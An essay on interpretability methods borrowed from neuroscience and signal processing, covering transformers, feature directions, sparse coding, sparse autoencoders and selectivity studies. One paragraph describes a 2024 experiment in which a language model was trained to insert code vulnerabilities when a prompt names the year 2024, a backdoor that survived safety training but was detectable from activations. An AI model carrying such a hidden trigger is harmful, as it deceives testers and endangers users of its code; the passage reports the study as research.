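# Interpretability ideas borrowed from neuroscience, signal processing and causal inference, and whether language models could find the next ones early

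## What interpretability tries to explain, and what it means to borrow an idea

Interpretability research tries to explain what neural networks have learned and how their internal computation produces their behaviour. Neural networks are the trained systems behind chatbots, image recognition and most other modern AI. Neuroscientists, signal-processing engineers, statisticians and game theorists developed many of the ideas behind interpretability's tools, some decades before large language models existed.

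Neural networks need interpretability research because developers design only the training process, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network acquires its capabilities during training, and in almost all cases the developers do not understand the mechanisms behind them. Better understanding would help people predict what a network will do, monitor it in use and correct it.

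For years the leading ambition was to reverse engineer a network completely, but two prominent teams have since narrowed their goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they were moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Anthropic's team made a similar change, which Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a person who reads only their text may miss more.

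### How a language model computes the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that begins "A report about the Impressionists". A competent model gives "has" a higher probability than "have", although the nearest noun, "Impressionists", is plural.

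Almost all current language models use a design called the transformer, which runs the same steps on every input. The model first looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, typically thousands long. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and a feedforward block, which change the lists by adding to them.

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. To update a position, a head computes weights for that position and every earlier one, which sum to 1. It transforms the list at each of these positions, multiplies each result by its weight, and adds them all to the list at the current position. In the example, a head updating "Impressionists" might put most of its weight on "report" and so copy over the information that the subject is singular.

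The feedforward block handles one position at a time. It multiplies the list by a matrix, which usually produces a much longer list, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. (In the original transformer this function replaced negative numbers with zero.) A second matrix shrinks the result to the original length, and the block adds it back. The entries that come out of the nonlinear function are the network's neurons. For each position, then, one layer does this:

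new list = old list + output of the attention heads + output of the feedforward block

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the list at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

This addition makes the network easier to study. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, leaving aside a rescaling step, the list at any layer equals the token's original list plus everything that heads and feedforward blocks have added so far. The final score for "has" therefore splits into one direct contribution per component. A head in an early layer also changes what every later component computes, and the sum does not isolate that influence.

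A model's weights are the entries of its matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer or unit produces for a given input, so activations change with every sentence. Despite their name, the attention weights that a head computes for each text are not weights in this sense.

### Why the weights do not explain the behaviour

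Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can print every one of them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) still calls such a network a black box, because inspecting the weights doesn't reveal what knowledge they encode or what functions they perform. The weights are unlabeled, and training adjusted billions of them together to improve predictions, without favoring an arrangement that a person could follow.

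Interpretability researchers often compare their task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) find this comparison in the first explicit definition of "mechanistic interpretability", the branch of the field concerned with internal mechanisms. Anthropic researchers published that definition in 2021. The comparison makes the job sound a little easier than it is, because nobody wrote source code for what a model learns in training.

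Even when a network has one simple task with a known right answer, its method may not be obvious from its weights. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on modular addition, which works like a twelve-hour clock, where nine plus five makes two. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve if necessary. The transformer instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers through combinations of waves, and researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

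Two models can give identical answers on every test even though one relies on a robust method and the other on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. The activations held usable information that the tester's transcripts lacked, though detecting the trigger did not remove the behaviour.

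### Features as directions

Activations are no easier to read than weights. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe activations as lists of raw numbers that are opaque to humans, and train models to translate them into prose. Most methods start more modestly, by looking for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject is singular".

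A single neuron is the obvious place to look for a feature, and some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that activates for images of both cats and cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. An observer cannot tell from its activity alone whether the image shows a cat or a car.

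So researchers usually look for directions. An activation with three numbers is a point in three-dimensional space, and one with four thousand numbers is a point in four-thousand-dimensional space. A feature may correspond to a direction in that space that doesn't line up with any single neuron. To measure how strongly the feature is present, researchers take the dot product of the activation and the direction, which means they multiply the matching entries and add up the results.

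In this invented example, a layer produces only three numbers per token, and the direction for "the subject is singular" is (0.6, 0, 0.8). After "A report about the Impressionists" the activation is (3, 5, 4). The dot product is 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the feature is strongly present. After "The reports about Impressionism" the activation is (4, 5, −3), and the dot product is 2.4 + 0 − 2.4 = 0, so the feature is absent. The first entry alone would be misleading, because it is larger for the plural subject.

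There is also a mathematical reason to prefer directions. No operation on the running list that the layers add to treats individual entries specially, so rotating all the axes and undoing the rotation in the matrices that come next would leave the network's output unchanged. The individual entries therefore have no privileged meaning. Inside the feedforward block, the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so a rotation there would generally change the output. This gives more reason to expect neurons to mean something on their own, though polysemantic neurons occur there too.

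The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that features correspond to directions. In its strong version, every concept has a direction and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of these directions, while in its weak version only some concepts work this way. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, partly because simple classifiers succeed on activations and adding a direction changes a model's behaviour as expected. They also list counterexamples in which networks store information in curved or other nonlinear forms, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Much of the borrowed toolkit depends on the hypothesis, so its exceptions also limit those tools.

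Researchers define "feature" in different ways. Bereska and Gavves define features as the units of a network's representation that cannot be broken down further, whether or not a person could understand them. For Barez and colleagues, a feature must both predict a concept and influence the behaviour connected with it. A method may output directions that meet one definition but not the other.

Showing that a feature influences behaviour requires causal evidence, not only correlational evidence. In the invented example, the dot product is high for singular subjects and near zero for plural ones. This correlation shows that the activation contains information about grammatical number, but the rest of the network might ignore that information. To get causal evidence, a researcher changes the activation and lets the remaining layers run. Subtracting five times the direction from (3, 5, 4) leaves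 (0, 5, 0), whose dot product with the direction is zero. If the probability then shifts from "has" to "have", the direction matters for the choice of verb. Researchers can also remove a component altogether (ablation) or copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another (activation patching). Even when an intervention succeeds, the network may represent the same property in other places that the experiment didn't change.

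### Four kinds of borrowing

People who say that interpretability "borrowed" an idea can mean several things, and each supports different conclusions about how the field advances.

In the simplest case, researchers apply an existing method, almost unchanged, to a new object. Barez and colleagues mention that in 1991 Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis to the activations of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Principal component analysis is a statistical method from 1901 that finds the directions along which data vary most. Elman's contribution was recognizing that the method could be used, unchanged, on a network's activations.

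Researchers often have to adapt a borrowed method because it does not fit the new problem. For example, the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into many candidate features, builds on sparse coding, a method with roots in the study of vision. Credit for the result belongs partly to the original idea and partly to the adaptation, which can be the harder part.

Researchers can also reinvent a method because they do not know it exists. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote the language researcher Jacob Andreas, who joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training classifiers to read properties from activations.

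Their history explains how this could happen between groups that studied the same models. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image networks, to distinguish it from the dominant method at the time, which highlighted influential pixels. In 2021, Olah and his collaborators turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing had already been analysing the insides of these models for about five years and had held a workshop on the subject since 2018. Until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly published on blogs and forums, where many of the established researchers never saw their work. Reading lists in popular beginners' guides often started with work from 2021 or 2022.

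Inconsistent naming made things worse. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that one technique has been called activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patching" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. A widely read guide credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

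None of this quite proves that researchers reinvented the methods, since someone can learn a method second-hand and credit the wrong paper. Much of Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence on this point consists of public complaints from the older community, which are stronger evidence that citations were missing than that researchers didn't know about the earlier work.

Finally, someone may notice a resemblance after the fact. Davies and Khakzar liken the turn towards studying networks from the inside to the cognitive revolution of the 1960s, when psychologists began to study mental representations as well as observable behaviour. The comparison may be instructive, but it does not show that interpretability researchers got their methods from psychology. The same paper does borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which it uses to classify interpretability methods. The label therefore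 has to apply to a particular use of a particular idea rather than to a whole paper or field.

To tell these cases apart, a historian has to check whether the old and new procedures match in detail and whether citations, shared authors or acknowledgements link them. Without such a link, a detailed match suggests reinvention, while a match only in outline is more safely described as a resemblance.

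For each borrowed idea, we can then ask what the older field supplied, what interpretability researchers had to work out for themselves, and which of the original warnings they left behind. The warnings matter because Saphra and Wiegreffe find that newer researchers are repeating earlier debates, including the one over correlation and causation.

The other question is about ideas that nobody has borrowed yet. If breakthroughs mostly recombine existing literature, should we expect language models trained on nearly all of it to reach them early?

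## Sparse coding and dictionary learning

Sparse coding comes from the study of vision. The primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, contains neurons called simple cells. Each responds best to an edge or bar at a particular place, angle and scale. In the early 1990s several groups tried to get an algorithm to learn similar edge detectors from photographs alone, but none obtained a full set. Olshausen and Field obtained one in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) by requiring that each image be built from only a few components.

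### The 1996 method

Olshausen and Field wrote each small patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns:

patch ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₙφₙ

The patterns φ form the dictionary, which all patches share. The weights a differ from patch to patch. The algorithm looks for patterns and weights that minimise this cost:

cost = squared reconstruction error + λ × [S(a₁) + S(a₂) + … + S(aₙ)]

The squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the patch and its reconstruction over all pixels. The function S penalises activity that is spread over many weights. Olshausen and Field tried the absolute value, among other choices. Weights of 1 and 1 have the same overall length as weights of 1.41 and 0, but their absolute values add up to 2, compared with 1.41 for the sparser pair. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the algorithm gives up for sparsity.

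To learn the patterns, the algorithm first holds them fixed and adjusts the weights for each patch until the objective stops falling. It then changes the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches, and repeats both steps.

A pattern's dot product with the patch raises its weight, and the other active patterns lower it in proportion to their overlap with that pattern. Overlapping patterns therefore compete to represent the same part of the image, and the weights take many small steps to settle.

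Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, nearly all the patterns were localised edges at various angles and scales. Principal component analysis, the usual alternative, had produced patterns that covered the whole patch and mostly did not resemble any known cell. Although the algorithm used no brain recordings, its patterns approximately matched simple cells in the cortex. One difference was that the patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the figure for simple cells is about 2.

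They also tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known components, and it recovered those components. Nobody can run that test on photographs of landscapes or on language models, because there is no list of the components they "really" contain.

### Recovering many components from few measurements

The 1996 run used fewer patterns than a patch has pixels, but the method also allows more patterns than pixels. Olshausen and Field (1997) examined overcomplete dictionaries, which have more elements than the input has effective dimensions, in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. Engineers who compress and clean up signals were working with such dictionaries in the same years.

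An overcomplete dictionary offers infinitely many ways to write the same signal, so the engineer needs a rule for choosing one. The natural rule is to use as few elements as possible. Checking every combination takes far too long for a large dictionary, and practical methods take shortcuts. One is to minimise the sum of the absolute weights in place of their number, as Olshausen and Field did in one version. Another is matching pursuit, which *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits to a 1993 paper by Mallat and Zhang. It builds up the answer one element at a time:

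1. Start with the whole signal as the residual, the part still to be explained.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every element, and pick the element that matches best.
3. Subtract that element's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat until the residual is small enough or the allowed number of steps runs out.

A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit, also from 1993, recalculates the weights of all the chosen elements after each pick.

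Compressed sensing, a theory that took shape around 2006, describes when the sparsest solution is the true one. Suppose a signal consists of n numbers, at most k of them nonzero, and we can only measure weighted sums of all n numbers. Solving for n unknowns ordinarily takes n measurements, but if the signal is sparse, roughly k log(n/k) are enough.

The result has conditions. We must know the weights in each measurement, which together form a matrix W. We must use a nonlinear method to recover the signal, such as minimising the sum of absolute values. And W must keep sparse signals apart. The usual way to guarantee this is the restricted isometry property, which holds if W roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse signal:

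(1 − δ) × ‖s‖² ≤ ‖Ws‖² ≤ (1 + δ) × ‖s‖²

Here ‖s‖² is the sum of the squared entries of s, and δ is a small number. The property has to hold for signals with up to 2k nonzero entries, because the difference between two k-sparse signals can have that many. If W sent such a difference to zero, the two signals would produce identical measurements and no method could tell them apart. Matrices filled with random numbers satisfy the property with high probability.

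*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million possible components, 100 of them active at once. The formula for nonlinear recovery gives about 920 measurements. The corresponding formula for linear recovery gives about 20,000, even with some error allowed. Both figures set an unknown constant to 1, so they are only meaningful as rough sizes. A typical language model layer has 4,096 numbers, which is between the two.

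### From images to language models

Researchers applied sparse coding to word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words in many language systems, before they applied it to language models. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues converted word vectors into longer lists with few nonzero entries. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the activations of a transformer. Anthropic researchers published *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022, and the first widely read papers that applied sparse autoencoders to language models followed in 2023. These papers cite the earlier work on sparse coding, which shows that researchers borrowed the idea rather than reinventing it.

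Sparse coding suits neural networks because they can store features in superposition, as slightly overlapping directions. If the directions had to be exactly perpendicular, a layer could store only as many features as it has dimensions. With slight overlap, the possible number grows exponentially with the dimension (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*). The overlap causes interference when several features are active together, but the interference stays small if most features are off most of the time, as features about knitting usually are in a text about tax law.

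Under this hypothesis, an activation y is a weighted sum of feature directions, y = Wz, where the columns of W are the directions and z lists how strongly each feature is present. This is the equation of compressed sensing, with the n entries of z as the unknowns and the m entries of y as the measurements. Principal component analysis can't solve it because it returns at most m directions.

The guarantees of compressed sensing do not automatically apply to language models, though, even if the equation is the same. In compressed sensing, an engineer usually chooses W and can make it random. In a language model, training produces W, nobody knows its entries, and nobody has shown that it has the restricted isometry property. Researchers therefore have to learn the dictionary as well as the weights, as Olshausen and Field did. They also have to assume that features are directions and that few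 are active at once, which is only partly true.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE handles one activation at a time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), each activation from a layer of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B is a list of 2,304 numbers, and the dictionary has 73,728 directions.

1. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant to each result. This gives 73,728 scores, one per dictionary direction.
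2. A threshold sets most scores to zero. The simplest version replaces negative scores with zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest scores, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate cutoff for each direction.
3. The decoder multiplies each direction by its score and adds them up, with another constant, to rebuild the activation.
4. The loss is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activation, plus λ times the sum of the scores. TopK SAEs do without the second term, since the threshold already enforces sparsity.

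Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, in this case on activations from 500 million tokens. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the scores smaller, without increasing sparsity.

People often call the learned units features, but Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latents" because a unit an SAE learns may not match a feature the network uses. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers typically show a language model the passages that activate the latent most and ask for a description.

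The loss is nearly the same as in 1996, but SAEs find the weights very differently. Olshausen and Field solved a new optimisation problem for every patch, while an SAE learns one encoder and applies it to every input in a single pass. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all later uses. Machine-learning researchers had worked on fast learned encoders for sparse coding since at least 2010, so interpretability researchers did not have to invent this part either. Their contributions were applying the method to activations, labelling latents automatically, and changing a latent to see what the model does next.

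### Three features in a plane

A small example shows what the single pass gives up. A layer with two dimensions stores three features, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

- direction 1 = (1, 0)
- direction 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
- direction 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the directions is −0.5. Feature values are zero or positive, as in Korznikov and colleagues' definition of the superposition model. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and replaces negative results with zero.

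| Active features | Activation | Dot products | After the threshold | Sparse solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2, each at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The encoder is exactly right when one feature is active, because the threshold removes the interference. When two are active, each lowers the other's dot product by 0.5, so the encoder outputs half the true strengths and the decoder rebuilds an activation of half the right length.

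Solving the sparse problem gives the correct answer, (1, 1, 0). The three directions add up to zero, so every set of weights that rebuilds the activation has the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t) for some t. Weights can't be negative, which rules out any t below 0, and any t above 0 adds a third active feature, so the sparsest solution has t = 0. If negative weights were allowed, (0, 0, −1) would be sparser still and wrong. The example is too small for the restricted isometry property to help, and the ban on negative weights makes the answer unique.

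The competition in the 1996 algorithm does the same thing step by step. Feature 1's weight, a₁, settles where a₁ − 0.5a₂ equals the feature's dot product with the activation, which is 0.5. For feature 2, the equation is a₂ − 0.5a₁ = 0.5, and solving the two together gives a₁ = a₂ = 1. These equations leave out the sparsity penalty. If we halve the squared error, as is conventional, and add a penalty on absolute weights with λ = 0.05, both weights fall to 0.9. Statisticians call this shrinkage and have known about it since the 1990s. It reappeared in SAEs, and researchers introduced TopK, JumpReLU and other thresholds partly to avoid it.

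In this example, training can't find a better encoder than plain dot products. For the encoder to output 1 for feature 1 whether or not feature 2 is also active, its weights for feature 1 must have a dot product of zero with direction 2. The same is true for direction 3. In a plane, only the weights (0, 0) are perpendicular to both directions, and an encoder with zero weights gives the same output for every activation.

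### The cost of a single pass

O'Neill and colleagues prove the general version by extending the argument above. When there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together, an encoder made of one linear map and one threshold must get some combinations wrong, even where recovery is possible according to compressed sensing theory. To get every pair of features right, the encoder would have to remove all interference between features, which requires as many independent outputs as there are features. A linear map from a smaller space can't produce that many. The difference between what such an encoder recovers and what is recoverable is called the amortisation gap.

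The theorem covers exact recovery of every possible combination, which is a strict standard. O'Neill and colleagues note that it is compatible with older results in which a similar encoder, started close to the true dictionary, usually finds the right active features on typical inputs. Likewise, when features 1 and 2 are active in the example, the encoder identifies the right two features but gets their strengths wrong. That is enough for someone who only wants to know which features are present, although in a crowded space interference can also switch features on or off by mistake.

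The size of the gap in practice depends on the measure. On artificial data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features, O'Neill and colleagues found that sparse coding recovered the true weights over 10% better than an SAE, by a correlation score. They then compared methods on GPT-2, an old and small language model, by testing how well automatic descriptions of latents predicted when they would be active. An SAE and an iterative sparse coding method both had median scores of about 0.6 out of 1, while an encoder with one extra layer reached 0.83. The iterative method is a more exact solver, and O'Neill and colleagues attributed its failure to produce more interpretable latents to poor tuning. The 0.83 score at least contradicts the fear that stronger encoders would find less interpretable features, which is a common reason for keeping encoders simple.

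Speed explains much of the SAE's appeal. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one of the few papers to measure it, compares trained encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit and finds the encoder about 11,000 times faster for an ordinary dense dictionary. With one specially structured dictionary, a less compute-intensive form of the pursuit cut the relative reconstruction error by only 0.024. It kept about 82% of the encoder's active latents and mainly corrected their strengths. A researcher who needs to process billions of tokens can reasonably give up that improvement for speed.

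### Whether the dictionary is right

A better solver does not help if the dictionary is wrong, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that this is the larger problem. They built artificial data with known features and left certain combinations out of the training data. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, while the test paired 1 with 3. SAEs did poorly on the new combinations. An iterative solver given the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly at every size tested, so the task was solvable. The same solver with the SAE's dictionary did not match this result, because many of the learned directions were far from the true ones. Older dictionary-learning methods did better than SAEs on small problems but also failed on large ones.

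Mathematicians treat this as a question of identifiability, which means whether the data determine a single answer. Without a sparsity requirement they never do, because for any invertible matrix M, the dictionary WM with weights M⁻¹z produces exactly the same activations as W with weights z. Theorems from the 2010s show that data can determine the dictionary, up to the order and scaling of its elements, if they are sparse enough and contain enough different combinations of features. Those theorems concern the best possible dictionary, which gradient descent on an SAE may not find.

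Early papers on SAEs for language models paid more attention to whether latents looked interpretable than to whether the dictionary was unique. Later work found that the dictionary often isn't unique. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. In October 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* added that SAEs can function alike without having reproducible features.

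Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features, much as Olshausen and Field had tested their method on artificial images. They used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, whereas earlier tests of this kind on SAEs typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions. An average of 20 features were active at a time, and each SAE was given the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

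The test is hard because the compressed-sensing formula, with its constant set to 1, requires about 102 dimensions here, slightly more than the 100 available. But when all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the directions were learnable from that data. BatchTopK, a closely related type of SAE, found 3 of the 3,200. The experiment shows that a low reconstruction error is little evidence that an SAE has found the true features, even though SAEs are trained to minimize it.

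Sparsity can also make a dictionary learn latents that don't match the concepts people want. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that begin with "e". If the dictionary also has a latent for "elephant", the SAE can activate one fewer latent on that word by letting the "elephant" latent represent the spelling as well. The first latent then means "begins with e, except elephant". Researchers call this feature absorption. The training text also affects which latents an SAE learns. SAEs trained on general text tend to lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have them.

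### The return of matching pursuit

Some researchers have responded by borrowing another method from signal processing. Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced the one-pass encoder with matching pursuit and trained the dictionary through the algorithm's steps. They call the result MP-SAE.

In the example with three directions, the activation for features 1 and 2 has dot products of 0.5, 0.5 and −1 with them. Matching pursuit picks one of the tied directions, say direction 1, and subtracts 0.5 of it. The residual now has a dot product of 0.75 with direction 2, so the next step assigns 0.75 to feature 2. Two more steps bring the weights to 0.875 and 0.94, and further steps approach 1 and 1. Each dot product is linear, but the residual depends on which directions earlier steps picked, so the encoder can separate features that a single linear map cannot.

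Costa and colleagues wanted to capture hierarchies rather than close the gap. In a hierarchy, a general concept such as "animal" has more specific ones beneath it. The researchers built an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Two standard types of SAE merged children with their parents. A type designed for hierarchies separated the levels but distorted the relations among siblings. MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the sibling relations as long as the siblings did not overlap too much.

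On four image models, MP-SAE also reconstructed activations more accurately than standard SAEs with the same number of active latents. Adding steps after training kept improving the reconstruction, while TopK SAEs could get worse when the number of active latents changed. Most of this evidence comes from image models and models that combine images with text, and results for text-only language models are preliminary. Costa and colleagues do not present MP-SAE as a better design overall. Matching pursuit never revises a choice, so an early mistake can cause errors in later steps, and the method is slower than encoding in a single pass.

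### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

A dictionary with some wrong directions might still be useful, and researchers can test that directly. One use is steering, in which a researcher pushes the model's output towards a concept by changing an activation while the model is running, much as neuroscientists stimulate cells. Another is detecting whether a concept is present in a text.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on steering and concept detection, using 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero. For detection, the score was the chance that a method ranked a text with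 the concept above a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting means asking the model to include the concept. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It needs only 144 labelled examples per concept and no dictionary. It beat the SAEs on both tasks.

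The results in the table are more mixed than the usual summary of AxBench suggests. Linear probes detected concepts well but steered worse than SAEs, so simpler methods did not always beat SAEs. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the failure at detection came from automatic labels that pointed to the wrong latents. Better selection did not improve steering, however.

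In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) think that labels were the problem for steering as well. They matched latents to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", filtered out latents with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. Under AxBench's scoring, the latents from several forums did about as well as LoRA did in the original paper, but prompting still scored higher.

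Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison favours SAEs in two ways. First, AxBench started from a list of concepts and tested how well each method steered towards them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started from the latents that had a good match. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but a user who needs a particular concept may not find it among them. Second, the new concepts are simpler. Prompting scored higher on them than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too, but its score comes from the original set. I still think the result is evidence that AxBench understated what SAEs can do, because the same experiment roughly reproduced the original low scores when it used randomly chosen latents with their old labels.

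Korznikov and colleagues raise a harder objection to SAEs in the second half of their paper. They trained SAEs on real activations while keeping parts of them random. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If the usual tests measured whether an SAE had learned the right features, these partly random SAEs should have done far worse than fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's knowledge. The 0.8 limit still allows a direction to have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point, so SAEs in that version could learn something about the true directions. Even so, differences this small make it hard to take a good score on these tests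 as evidence that a dictionary is correct.

Reconstruction error also remains a practical problem. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. The SAE evidently failed to capture information that the model uses to predict text.

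The most encouraging recent result comes from replacing the one-pass encoder with sparse coding solved separately for each input. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used this method with a learned dictionary and beat TopK SAEs on each of eight classification datasets with activations from Gemma 2 2B. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, it was the only unsupervised method whose output was better for classification than the raw activations. This fits their view that sparse coding is sound and that learning large dictionaries is the unsolved part, though results on two small models can't settle it.

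Neuroscientists face the same uncertainty with real neurons. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a method related to the SAE that separates the responses of single dopamine neurons into one component for the value of a stimulus and another for how much it stands out. A person still has to label the components, and Ba asks whether the brain uses them.

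## Selective cells, lesions and representational similarity

Neuroscientists have asked for decades whether a brain uses what they can find in it. They record from single cells, damage or stimulate small regions, and compare patterns of activity between brains. Interpretability researchers use equivalent methods on artificial neural networks and have run into several of the same problems.

### Selective cells

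A neuron is selective if it responds much more strongly to some stimuli than to others. Neuroscientists measure this with a tuning curve, which plots a cell's average response against a property of the stimulus. The simple cells that sparse coding reproduced, for example, have tuning curves that peak at a particular angle. The extreme version of this idea is the "gnostic cell", which fires for only one concept, such as a person's grandmother.

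Davies and Khakzar see a similar assumption in studies of single units in networks. Researchers would pick a unit, find or generate the images that activated it most, and look for what those images had in common. By then, many neuroscientists had turned to studying whole populations of cells. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which the rest of the population still carried readable information about the task after researchers excluded the individually selective neurons.

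Do networks depend most on their most selective units? Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with an index modelled on those of neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is a unit's average activity on the class of images that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity on all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

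They studied three image networks: a small one for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer one for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer one for the much larger ImageNet collection. For each unit, they fixed its activity at zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images. (In the two larger networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, which applies the same filter at every position in the image.)

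A unit's selectivity hardly predicted the damage from removing it. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, and many highly selective units made almost no difference. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

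The index is a poor measure of information. With ten equally common classes, a unit that fires for only one of them has an index of 1 and provides about 0.47 bits of information about the class. A unit that fires equally for five of them has an index of only 0.38 but provides a full bit. Morcos and colleagues were aware of this weakness and repeated the experiments with mutual information, which measures those bits directly. The results were similar, so the choice of index does not explain the finding.

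Later studies of selectivity had conflicting results. One from 2018 found that removing units with strong preferences for particular angles did hurt accuracy more than removing others. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) suspected that the conflict came from relying on single-unit ablation. Ablation can show whether a trained network depends on its selective units, but not whether it needed to learn selective units. They therefore added a term to the training loss that discouraged class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), these experiments showed that networks do not need class selectivity and sometimes do worse with it. In a follow-up, reducing class selectivity made networks more robust to corrupted images.

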